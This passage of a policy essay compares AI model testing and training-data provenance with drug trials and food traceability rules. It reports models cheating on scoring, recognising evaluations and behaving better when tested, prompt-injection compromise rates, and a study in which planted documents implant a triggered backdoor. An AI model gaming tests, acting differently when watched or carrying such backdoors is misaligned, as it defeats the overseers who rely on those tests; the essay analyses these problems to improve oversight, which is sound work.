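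A threshold needs to be more accurate when it places heavier requirements on the companies above it. Under SB 53, a company wrongly placed above the threshold has to publish documents and report incidents. If it also had to wait for a regulator's approval, as the maker of a Class III medical device does, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market for months. A crude compute threshold is tolerable for disclosure and reporting rules, but an approval regime would also need a way to reconsider individual cases, as the EU act provides.

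## Standardised tests and what they can prove

Once a model crosses a compute threshold, someone has to test it. Drug regulators have spent decades learning how to get reliable results from tests, because the company that tests a drug also profits from a good result. Their main tool is the clinical trial, and many of its rules are meant to limit the company's ability to choose a flattering result.

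### The clinical trial as a measuring procedure

Researchers usually test a new drug on people in three phases. In Phase I they give it to perhaps 20 to 100 volunteers, mostly healthy, to find out which doses people tolerate. In Phase II they give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease, to look for signs that it works and for common side effects. In Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers put more people at risk only when the results so far justify it.

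AI developers release models in stages, much as drug companies run trials in phases. They test a model internally, share it with selected partners and then open it to the public. But the partners use the model for their own work and report whatever they notice, whereas doctors in a drug trial examine every patient on a schedule. The developer also decides for itself when to move to the next stage, while the FDA can halt a drug trial between phases or during one.

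Before a trial starts, the company writes a protocol, which sets out who will take part, what doses they will get and how statisticians will analyse the results. The protocol also names a primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the drug worked, such as the share of patients alive after a year. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of looking effective on any one measure. If the company records 20 independent measures and picks the best afterwards, the chance that the drug looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists testing under a protocol agreed with the FDA among the core features that reduce risk.

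AI evaluation mostly lacks this discipline. A developer can run fifty benchmarks and report only the dozen with the best scores in its launch announcement. Safety frameworks commit developers to some kinds of test, but often let them choose the tasks later.

Phase III drug trials normally assign patients at random either to get the new drug or to join a control group that doesn't, so a difference in outcomes probably comes from the drug. AI benchmarks have a weak equivalent in the scores of older models or human experts. To find out whether a model helps people do harm, testers would need to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine. Such studies exist, but they are slow and expensive. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a controlled study of ordinary programming with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers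 thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools than without. Those tools are long out of date, but a survey without a control group would have produced the opposite result.

Drug trials are also hard to hide. A company must file its plans with the FDA and list most later-stage trials in a public registry. Turner and colleagues showed why this matters in 2008, when they compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant studies with the published journal articles. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials looked positive, whereas the FDA's analysis found that 51 per cent were.

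No comparable register exists for AI tests. A developer with a worrying result and a reassuring one could publish only the second, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation*, point out that hospitals, research funders and outside statisticians all see drug trials happening, while some internal AI testing may leave no detailed record. They also cite evidence of a weakness in the drug system. A study of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

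The FDA can also inspect the underlying data and compare what a company submitted with the original patient records. AI testing could do better than medicine here, because a computer can save a complete transcript of every run at almost no cost. At present, the developer usually holds the transcripts and decides who sees them.

A deeper difference, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that doctors know many of the ways a drug can hurt someone, while AI testers have no comparable list of harms. Researchers have established ways to measure liver damage from a drug, for instance, and to estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. AI testers may overlook a serious risk, as financial regulators did before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug researchers can also pool results from thousands of patients because everyone took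 the same molecule, but customers may fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and then the earlier results may no longer apply.

### What a standard AI test has to fix

Two laboratories can test the same model on the same subject and get very different results if they set up the test differently. A usable standard must therefore specify at least six things. The table gives an invented example for a test of hacking ability.

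| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 unpublished programs with known security flaws |
| Tools and surrounding software | The same command line and memory system for every model, with no internet access |
| Spending limit | $50 of computing per task |
| Safeguards | One round with refusals and filters on, another with them off |
| Scoring rule | The attack must work; a run that tampers with the scoring counts as a failure and goes into a separate tally |
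| Who runs it | A body that neither built the model nor depends on its developer for money |

The tasks can be faulty even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI compiled in 2024, using professional programmers to remove bad ones. It became the usual test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a flawed check that a model working from scratch would fail. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that it had suggested as a replacement. Any law that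 relied on a benchmark would need someone to keep auditing it.

The software around a model can affect its test score as much as the model itself does. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work them out by playing. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works from. If a law had applied stricter duties to models scoring above 80 per cent, whether Astra was covered would have depended on which software was used in the test.

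Neither score is a mistake. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models because every model gets the same software. The higher score is probably more relevant to a safety limit, since customers and attackers can use OpenAI's features too. A standard therefore has to specify what the result is for. To find out how dangerous a model could become, the tester should give it the best tools a capable user could find.

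A score on a test without a spending limit also depends partly on how much the tester is willing to pay for computing. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on an older set of puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 75.7 per cent within the normal budget and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

A low score can mean that a model lacks knowledge or that its safeguards made it refuse to answer. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the data company Scale AI built it with the federal testing centre formerly called CAISI. Top models got about 67 per cent right, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as risky. If they had refused, a tester who counted only correct answers could have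 mistaken the refusals for a lack of knowledge. A regulator needs tests with safeguards off, to learn what someone could do after stealing the model or breaking its defences, as well as tests with safeguards on, to learn what an ordinary user will encounter.

A scoring rule has to specify how to count runs in which the model cheats. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it produced three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not regard the figures as robust. In an invented example of 100 runs on tasks of the same length, a model completes 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 65 per cent if it counts as success, and 56 per cent if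 the tester excludes those runs. Because METR's threshold is 50 per cent, the choice determines whether tasks of that length are within the model's horizon.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat on tests. The testing company Gray Swan measured, across 25 scenarios, how often models exploited gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test with gaps in its scoring would therefore help some companies' models far more than others.

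Who runs a test affects its quality and whether anyone believes it. Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and controls the conclusions, but it has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. The American government's own tester is weak. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the former CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

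The British institute could provide a second opinion, as European drug regulators do when they review a medicine that the FDA has also examined. However, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American authorities had finished. The delay may be short, but independent repetition is one of the few ways to find out that a test went wrong, and two government bodies using the same specification would be well placed to repeat each other's tests.

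### How much a clean result proves

Testers who look for dangerous behaviour often report that a model failed none of their runs. How much reassurance this gives depends on the number of runs. Let p be the true chance that the model fails on one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

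(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a model that fails once in a hundred runs on average would still pass 300 in a row about one time in twenty. The tester therefore can't confidently rule out a 1 per cent failure rate, which would mean about 100,000 failures in ten million uses.

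| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Drug trials have the same limitation. International guidance on medicines for long-term use suggests that about 1,500 people should take a drug before it is approved. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. Regulators accept this partly because they keep monitoring drugs after approval, and partly because a rare side effect usually harms only the patients who have it. One successful attempt to get help with a biological weapon could harm a great many people, so even the last row of the table might not be reassuring enough.

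Tests give much firmer grounds for restricting a model than for clearing it. A single successful attack shows that a model can carry out that attack, but failed attempts, however many, don't show that it can't, because the next tester may have a better method. This is a problem for proposals, such as Dunlop's, that developers prove a model is safe.

The 3/n rule also depends on assumptions that AI tests often don't meet. The runs have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model behaves almost identically on each repeat, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. The scorer has to notice every failure, and the tester can't quietly discard a bad batch and start again. The test cases also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a product that people use for almost anything.

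Malicious users deliberately break the last assumption. They search for requests that work instead of sending a random sample, and they can keep trying. Gray Swan's tests included instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document that a model reads. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a compromise rate of 2.3 per cent. With that chance on each of 50 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The most vulnerable model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a rate of 94.3 per cent, so an attacker would rarely need a second attempt.

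### Models that recognise a test

Test results are most misleading when a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Similarly, before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, so repeating the test would have produced the same clean results. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

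Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but never suspects a test during real use. Out of 300 clean runs, only about 30 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the 3/n upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, even three million clean runs provide no evidence about real use.

Carpenter and Ezell listed this as a concern in 2024, and researchers have since measured parts of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that a model can often tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it acts on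 the difference unprompted.

Two other studies from 2025 suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But models misbehaved less when their written reasoning identified the situation as a test, and the training had made such reasoning more common, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of their tests.

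These models are now several generations old, and the figures for voiced suspicion count only what a model wrote down. A newer model might recognise more tests but mention it less. Gray Swan's cheating rates don't measure recognition either, because a model can exploit a scoring gap without recognising that it is being tested, and a well-behaved model may recognise a test.

Drug researchers have a partial equivalent in blinding, where patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. AI testers would have to keep the model blind by making tests indistinguishable from real work. They could build the tests from records of actual use, much as the Volkswagen researchers tested cars on the road, but developers hold most of those records, which contain private conversations. Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding methods that study a model's internal workings, which could in principle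 reveal a difference that doesn't show in its behaviour. Until such methods are reliable, a standard test report should at least state how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and compare its behaviour when it did and didn't show them.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The United States has begun to build one official test, and most of it is secret. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They must create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes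 the determination after consulting other officials.

A covered model can still go on sale. The label determines which models developers may offer for the government's voluntary review. Because the benchmark covers hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude models whose parameters anyone can download. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can take them back, although officials can test them after release without special access.

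The government finished the surrounding framework by its August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not publish the final text even though the framework itself was not classified. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the text, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the group's website. At the end of October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of these records, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

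Keeping a hacking test secret has advantages. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Developers also can't train their models on questions they have never seen. Government testers can draw on knowledge that companies lack. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who praised the order because the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems.

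The process creates problems for nearly everyone outside it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. It adds that a foreign developer may hesitate to give its model to an American spy agency. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries in the industry that firms that missed the private briefings won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

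Outsiders also can't check whether the test works. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read the problems and their checks. A classified benchmark may have the same faults, but only the agencies that built it could find them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, since they have the necessary clearances and take no money from AI developers. That would be an improvement, but these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. The NSA also has an interest in getting powerful models early, because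 it wants them for its own use.

A regulator can keep most of the benefits of secrecy, and avoid most of the harm, by hiding its test questions but publishing its rules. Examination boards do this when they publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret until the day. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a similar argument from export control law, under which the government has for decades published thresholds such as the length of encryption keys while keeping its methods classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, and to give a developer written reasons and a way to appeal. A published threshold might encourage some developers to stop just below it, or to make a model appear weaker than it is, but a general description would give them little new help because they already know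 when a model is unusually good at hacking.

### Whether everyone should take the same tests

The main argument for common tests is that they allow fair comparisons. Gray Swan put models from several companies through the same scenarios, and the results would be hard to reconstruct from the companies' own reports. Common tests also stop developers from choosing tests that suit them. Google could truthfully announce that its Gemini 4 Argon had the best resistance to hidden instructions without mentioning the cheating rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer who saw only that announcement would get a misleading impression.

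The usual objection to standardised tests is that developers will train models to pass them. Unlike a chemist, who can't teach a molecule to do well in a trial, a developer can adjust a model until it performs well on almost any known set of questions. Sometimes that is what a regulator wants. If training a model to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes also makes it refuse unfamiliar versions of the request, the test has done some good. Such training is a problem when the model learns to handle the test questions but not unfamiliar versions of them.

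Keeping the questions private helps. Scale AI did this with DualChem because models overfit to widely distributed tests, its policy head told FedScoop. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is taking a similar approach with a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But when a tester sends private questions to a model running on the developer's own computers, the developer receives a copy. Testers then need a contract that stops the developer from keeping the questions, a copy of the model on their own machines, or a steady supply of new questions, which are expensive because experts have to write and check each one.

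Another objection is that tests go out of date faster than governments can write rules. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. A law that named the test in March could have been close to useless before the regulator had finished its guidance. A sensible law would leave out particular benchmarks, fix the procedure, including the six settings and a duty to register each test before running it, and let a technical body replace the tasks. Drug law developed in a similar way. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's review standards changed as pharmacology did, and that cancer researchers did much to shape the phased trial.

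A common test can also narrow everyone's attention to the harms its designers thought of. Drug trials deal with this by combining a fixed endpoint with an open-ended duty to record what goes wrong. If patients in a heart drug trial start losing their hair, the doctors record it, even though hair loss isn't in the protocol. AI testers could do the same by running the common tests first and then giving experts a fixed number of days to look for anything else. The experts' search wouldn't produce scores comparable across companies, but it would be more likely to find a danger nobody had listed.

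## Provenance reports on training data and model origins

A provenance report records what went into an AI model and who supplied it, as food law requires companies to do for their products. It adds to what testers can learn, since they can examine only the finished model. The EU and California already require parts of such a report. Advocates often call these disclosures "nutrition labels for AI". The supply records behind food labels may be a better comparison, because the labels themselves are meant for shoppers.

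### Food labels and supply records

American companies must list the ingredients of packaged food in descending order of weight. They can use general terms such as "spices" or "natural flavour" for some ingredients, but they must name any of nine major allergens, including milk, peanuts and sesame. The list usually omits quantities and doesn't name suppliers, so it wouldn't show that a biscuit maker had bought flour from a contaminated mill.

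The Nutrition Facts panel, which most packaged food has carried since 1994, lists the calories, fat, sodium and other nutrients in a serving. It describes the finished food, so a laboratory can check the figures. The FDA treats the label as wrong if the food has over 20 per cent more sodium or calories than listed. The closest AI counterpart is therefore a table of test results in a system card, while a summary of training data is more like the ingredient list.

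Buyers use the ingredient list mainly to avoid certain ingredients and the nutrition panel to compare products. The panel can also lead producers to change a recipe, because few companies want to print an embarrassing number. Neither label helps investigators much when they need to trace a fault to its source.

Investigators need supply records to trace an outbreak to its source. Food companies have long had to record their immediate suppliers and customers, but investigators then have to combine the records of every company in the chain. National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026) reports that investigators often took weeks to narrow down the possible sources of past romaine lettuce outbreaks. Meanwhile, companies with no connection to the outbreak had to halt shipments or recall their products because nobody could rule them out.

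In 2022, the FDA issued its *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, which covers higher-risk foods such as leafy greens, tomatoes, eggs, and some cheeses and seafood. Companies must make a record at each "critical tracking event," such as harvesting, first packing, shipping, receiving or transforming a food. Each record must contain "key data elements," including quantities, locations and a lot code.

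Suppose a packer boxes lettuce from one field and gives the batch a lot code. Every later company that ships or receives the boxes has to keep that code. A factory that chops the lettuce into a salad mix creates a new code and links it to the old one. In an outbreak, the FDA can demand a sortable spreadsheet from any of these companies, normally within 24 hours, and follow the codes in either direction. The records end at the shop or restaurant, which doesn't have to record which customers bought the salad.

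So far no company has had to comply. The original deadline was January 2026, but Congress has ordered the FDA not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. According to National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026), the agency proposed in October to raise the cutoff for sparing shops and restaurants from $250,000 to $1 million in annual food sales, and called a November meeting on possible changes to lot-level tracking. Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, wrote that the rule's survival would be decided on 11 December. Advocates of provenance reports can borrow the rule's design, but they can't yet claim that it works.

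### What a provenance report would contain

A full report would have at least eight kinds of entry.

| Entry | What the developer would record | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Each dataset, its origin, and the dates of collection and first use | Finding models trained on a bad batch |
| Licences | The terms on which the developer got the data | Checking copyright claims |
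| Personal data | Whether the data describe identifiable people, and how | Answering privacy complaints |
| Synthetic data | Material that a model generated, with that model's version | Following a fault from one model to another |
| Filtering | What the developer removed and by what method | Finding out whether test questions stayed in |
| Parent models | Any model that the developer fine-tuned, merged or distilled | Finding inherited faults |
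| Data contractors | Companies whose staff wrote, labelled or rated data | Finding other customers of a bad supplier |
| Compute used | The number of operations at each stage of training | Deciding whether a law covers the model |

Some entries can be checked against each other. Initial training of a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND. If the developer reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, the other four-fifths may have gone into a long course of reinforcement learning or into training on data that the report leaves out.

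The entries on synthetic data and parent models are easy to overlook because inspecting the data may reveal nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the sequences never mentioned them. A model trained to misbehave produced a similar result. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A report therefore has to name the exact model that generated the data as well as describe the data.

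### What the laws and proposals require

The EU's public summary is the most detailed of the disclosures now in force. Providers of general-purpose models must fill in a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. They must name the large public datasets they used, say when their software collected material from the web, and list the top 10 per cent of website domains by the amount of content taken (smaller companies can list fewer). The template requires much less detail about quantity, since it puts every text collection above 10 trillion tokens in the same band. Providers must also keep a fuller file, including the provenance of the data and the compute used, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with these duties.

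California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems available to people in the state and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It requires a respectable list of disclosures about training data, but legislators weakened the requirements before passing the bill. After opponents complained about trade secrets and vague terms, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges for the number of data points (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

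The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Federal Trade Commission write the detailed rules. It has the best American provision on lineage. A company that builds a covered model on another covered model would have to link to the original's disclosure page and report its own significant changes. But because the bill exempts open-source models, a company that built on an exempt model might have no disclosure page to link to. The bill also doesn't list licences, synthetic data or contractors among its required disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that AI companies have asked for a single federal rule to replace differing state rules. Even so, as of late August, LegiScan's *US HB8094* listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee in March 2026.

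A registry would put the information in a government database instead of on a website. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed a confidential one that developers would fill in before deployment and check twice a year. Their summary includes the "amount, type, and provenance" of training data, but their detailed recommendation omits provenance. It requires only the number of tokens, accurate to within 5 per cent, and the types of data, chosen from a list with options such as text, human voices or biological data. They expected developers to strongly resist naming sources, since datasets are a competitive advantage and a list could invite lawsuits, and they didn't want that resistance to delay the registry. Omitting provenance may have been politically sensible, but it leaves out the information most needed for tracing.

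The shortest proposal comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in light rules. *AI Model Facts*, by Perault, suggests a fact sheet with the model's release date, training data cutoff date, languages, the company's headquarters, links to its terms and some benchmark scores. Perault argues that longer disclosures would burden start-ups most, because they have few lawyers, and that some would violate free-speech law. The sheet would help a customer choose a chatbot, but it would give an investigator almost no information about what is in the model.

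| Entry | EU public summary | AB 2013 | Transparency Act | Proposed registry | AI Model Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Large public datasets and main scraped domains by name | High-level summary | "Sufficiently detailed" summary | No | No |
| Dates | Period of web collection | Collection and first use | Cutoff date | No | Cutoff date |
| Licences | Whether the provider has any | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | No | No | No |
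| Personal data | Whether training used customers' data | Yes or no | Demographic make-up | Broad types, such as images of people | No |
| Synthetic data | Yes, with the generating models | Yes or no | No | No | No |
| Filtering | Illegal content and copyright opt-outs | Cleaning and changes | Data governance in general | No | No |
| Parent models | Name of the base model | No | Link to the base model's page | The developer's own model family | No |
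| Data contractors | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compute used | In the file for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes, within 10 per cent | No |

Perault would exempt companies that fine-tune somebody else's model, because they don't know how the original developer trained it. Downstream food companies have the same problem, but the traceability rule only requires a salad factory to record the lot code it received and the one it created, not the history of the field. A start-up could record the exact version of the base model, its own added data and the version it released. This is much less work than describing the base model's training, and without it the records would stop at the original developer's first customer.

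### Tracing a poisoned source

An attacker can poison training data by planting documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour, and may not need many. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Frontier models are much bigger and gibberish is fairly harmless, so the study doesn't settle how easily an attacker could plant a more harmful behaviour in a frontier model.

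Suppose a contractor called Quarry copies a programming forum in March and sells the copy to AI developers. In June, security researchers discover that someone planted 300 posts on the forum in February. The posts teach a model to leave a security hole in its code whenever the request contains a particular phrase. A regulator would need records to find every model that might have learned this.

| Step | Record needed | What the regulator can establish |
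|---|---|---|
| Quarry copies the forum | Lot code Q-17, web address, date | Q-17 contains the planted posts |
| Quarry sells the copy | Buyers and delivery dates | Two developers, Alder and Birch, have it |
| Birch filters its data | Filter version and a list of removed documents | Birch's filter removed all 300 posts |
| Alder filters and mixes its data | The same, plus a new code for the mixture | 260 posts stayed in |
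| Alder trains a model | Model version and mixture code | Alder-1 is exposed |
| Alder distils a small model from it | Version of the parent model | Alder-Mini is exposed |
| Cedar, a medical software firm, fine-tunes Alder-Mini | Version of the parent model | Cedar's product is exposed |

An exposed model may not be faulty. Alder-Mini learned from Alder-1's answers, which may never have included the dangerous phrase. The regulator still has to test three models, but not every model on the market. The records also clear Birch, which would otherwise be in the same position as the lettuce companies that had to stop shipping.

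Lot codes can't trace every route by which the planted posts could reach a developer. Other websites may have quoted the posts, in which case a developer that never dealt with Quarry could have collected them itself. To find out, the regulator would need each developer to search its training data for the posts. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, meaning a yes or no answer on whether a given document is in the data. They found no current policy that requires it. A search for exact wording would also miss paraphrases and translations.

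If Alder had published Alder-Mini's parameters, strangers could have downloaded them, merged them with another model and released the result under a new name. Like the customers who took the salad home, these people would have had the product, but they could also have made and distributed new versions of it. People also post models' answers online, usually without anything to show which model wrote them, and the next web crawl collects them.

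An open record of training data can help outsiders trace harmful material to the models trained on it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to about five billion images, included suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside checks confirmed over 1,000 such images. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, had said they trained it on LAION's data, so Thiel could name it as affected. LAION withdrew the list, but people had already downloaded the model and built many variants of it. If a company had collected the same images privately, outsiders probably could not have made the connection.

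In both examples, someone found the bad data first and then looked for the models. Tracing a model's bad behavior back to the data that caused it is harder. In a food outbreak, scientists can match the DNA of bacteria from patients with that of bacteria from a factory. AI researchers have methods for estimating which documents influenced an answer, but these take a lot of computation and are still unreliable for the largest models. A provenance report would narrow the search to the data a model used, which might still be trillions of tokens.

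### Compliance so far

Developers may already keep good internal records, but their public statements offer little evidence of this. Soon after AB 2013 took effect in January 2026, Shen and colleagues read the statements that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted. In a short document, OpenAI said that it used public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google covered its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, in one brief statement, acknowledging that datasets may include copyrighted works and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. None of the three statements was specific enough to help an author or a user protect their rights. A fourth developer, xAI, had sued to block the law.

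Three documents are too few for a survey, and reading them can't establish whether they are true. Most of the paper is about why disclosure laws disappoint, which it attributes to three gaps. The first, the specification gap, is between a law's purpose and what it makes companies reveal. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs membership access, but under AB 2013 she learns only that the data include some copyrighted works.

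The second is an enforcement gap. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, sets no format and provides no way to check a statement's accuracy. A developer that answers fully also gives copyright owners material for a lawsuit, so a vague answer is safer. The last is an impact gap. Accurate information may change nothing if readers can't understand it or have no better model to switch to. The evidence for this comes mostly from other fields, such as home loans and privacy notices.

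Nutrition labels are a weak precedent for enforcement. Shen and colleagues cite FDA sampling from 1994 in which 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, and it stopped checking labels by random sampling.

Nobody can reliably work out from a trained model what data went into it, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a food. A model can retain a text without reproducing it, and it can piece together a passage that was never in its training data. Food law has a similar difficulty with sugar from genetically modified beet, because refining removes the modified material. The Department of Agriculture had generally excluded such highly refined foods from its rules on labelling "bioengineered" food. DLA Piper's *Food And Beverage News And Trends* (2026) reports that a federal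 appeals court found this to be a mistake, and that a lower court has struck out the exclusion, effective January 2028. Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline To Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule* adds that the department plans to issue replacement rules before then. If refined sugar does need a label, inspectors will have to use records to check its origin, as an AI regulator would with training data.

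The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began publishing in 2023, covers more companies. It scores each developer's disclosures out of 100. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The edition came out before AB 2013 took effect. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose most of the information the index covers and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask for it.

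### Whether labels change behaviour

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries to estimate the effects of food labels on buyers and producers separately. Labelling reduced buyers' calorie intake by 6.6 per cent and their fat intake by 10.6 per cent. Producers cut the sodium in their products by 8.9 per cent and artificial trans fat by 64.3 per cent, but there was no clear change in the products' total calories, saturated fat or fibre.

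The trans fat figure is striking but comes from only three studies. Companies also faced pressure from health campaigners, lawsuits and local bans to drop trans fat as labels were introduced, so the whole effect can't be credited to labelling. Even so, producers had a single number to lower and other fats to use instead.

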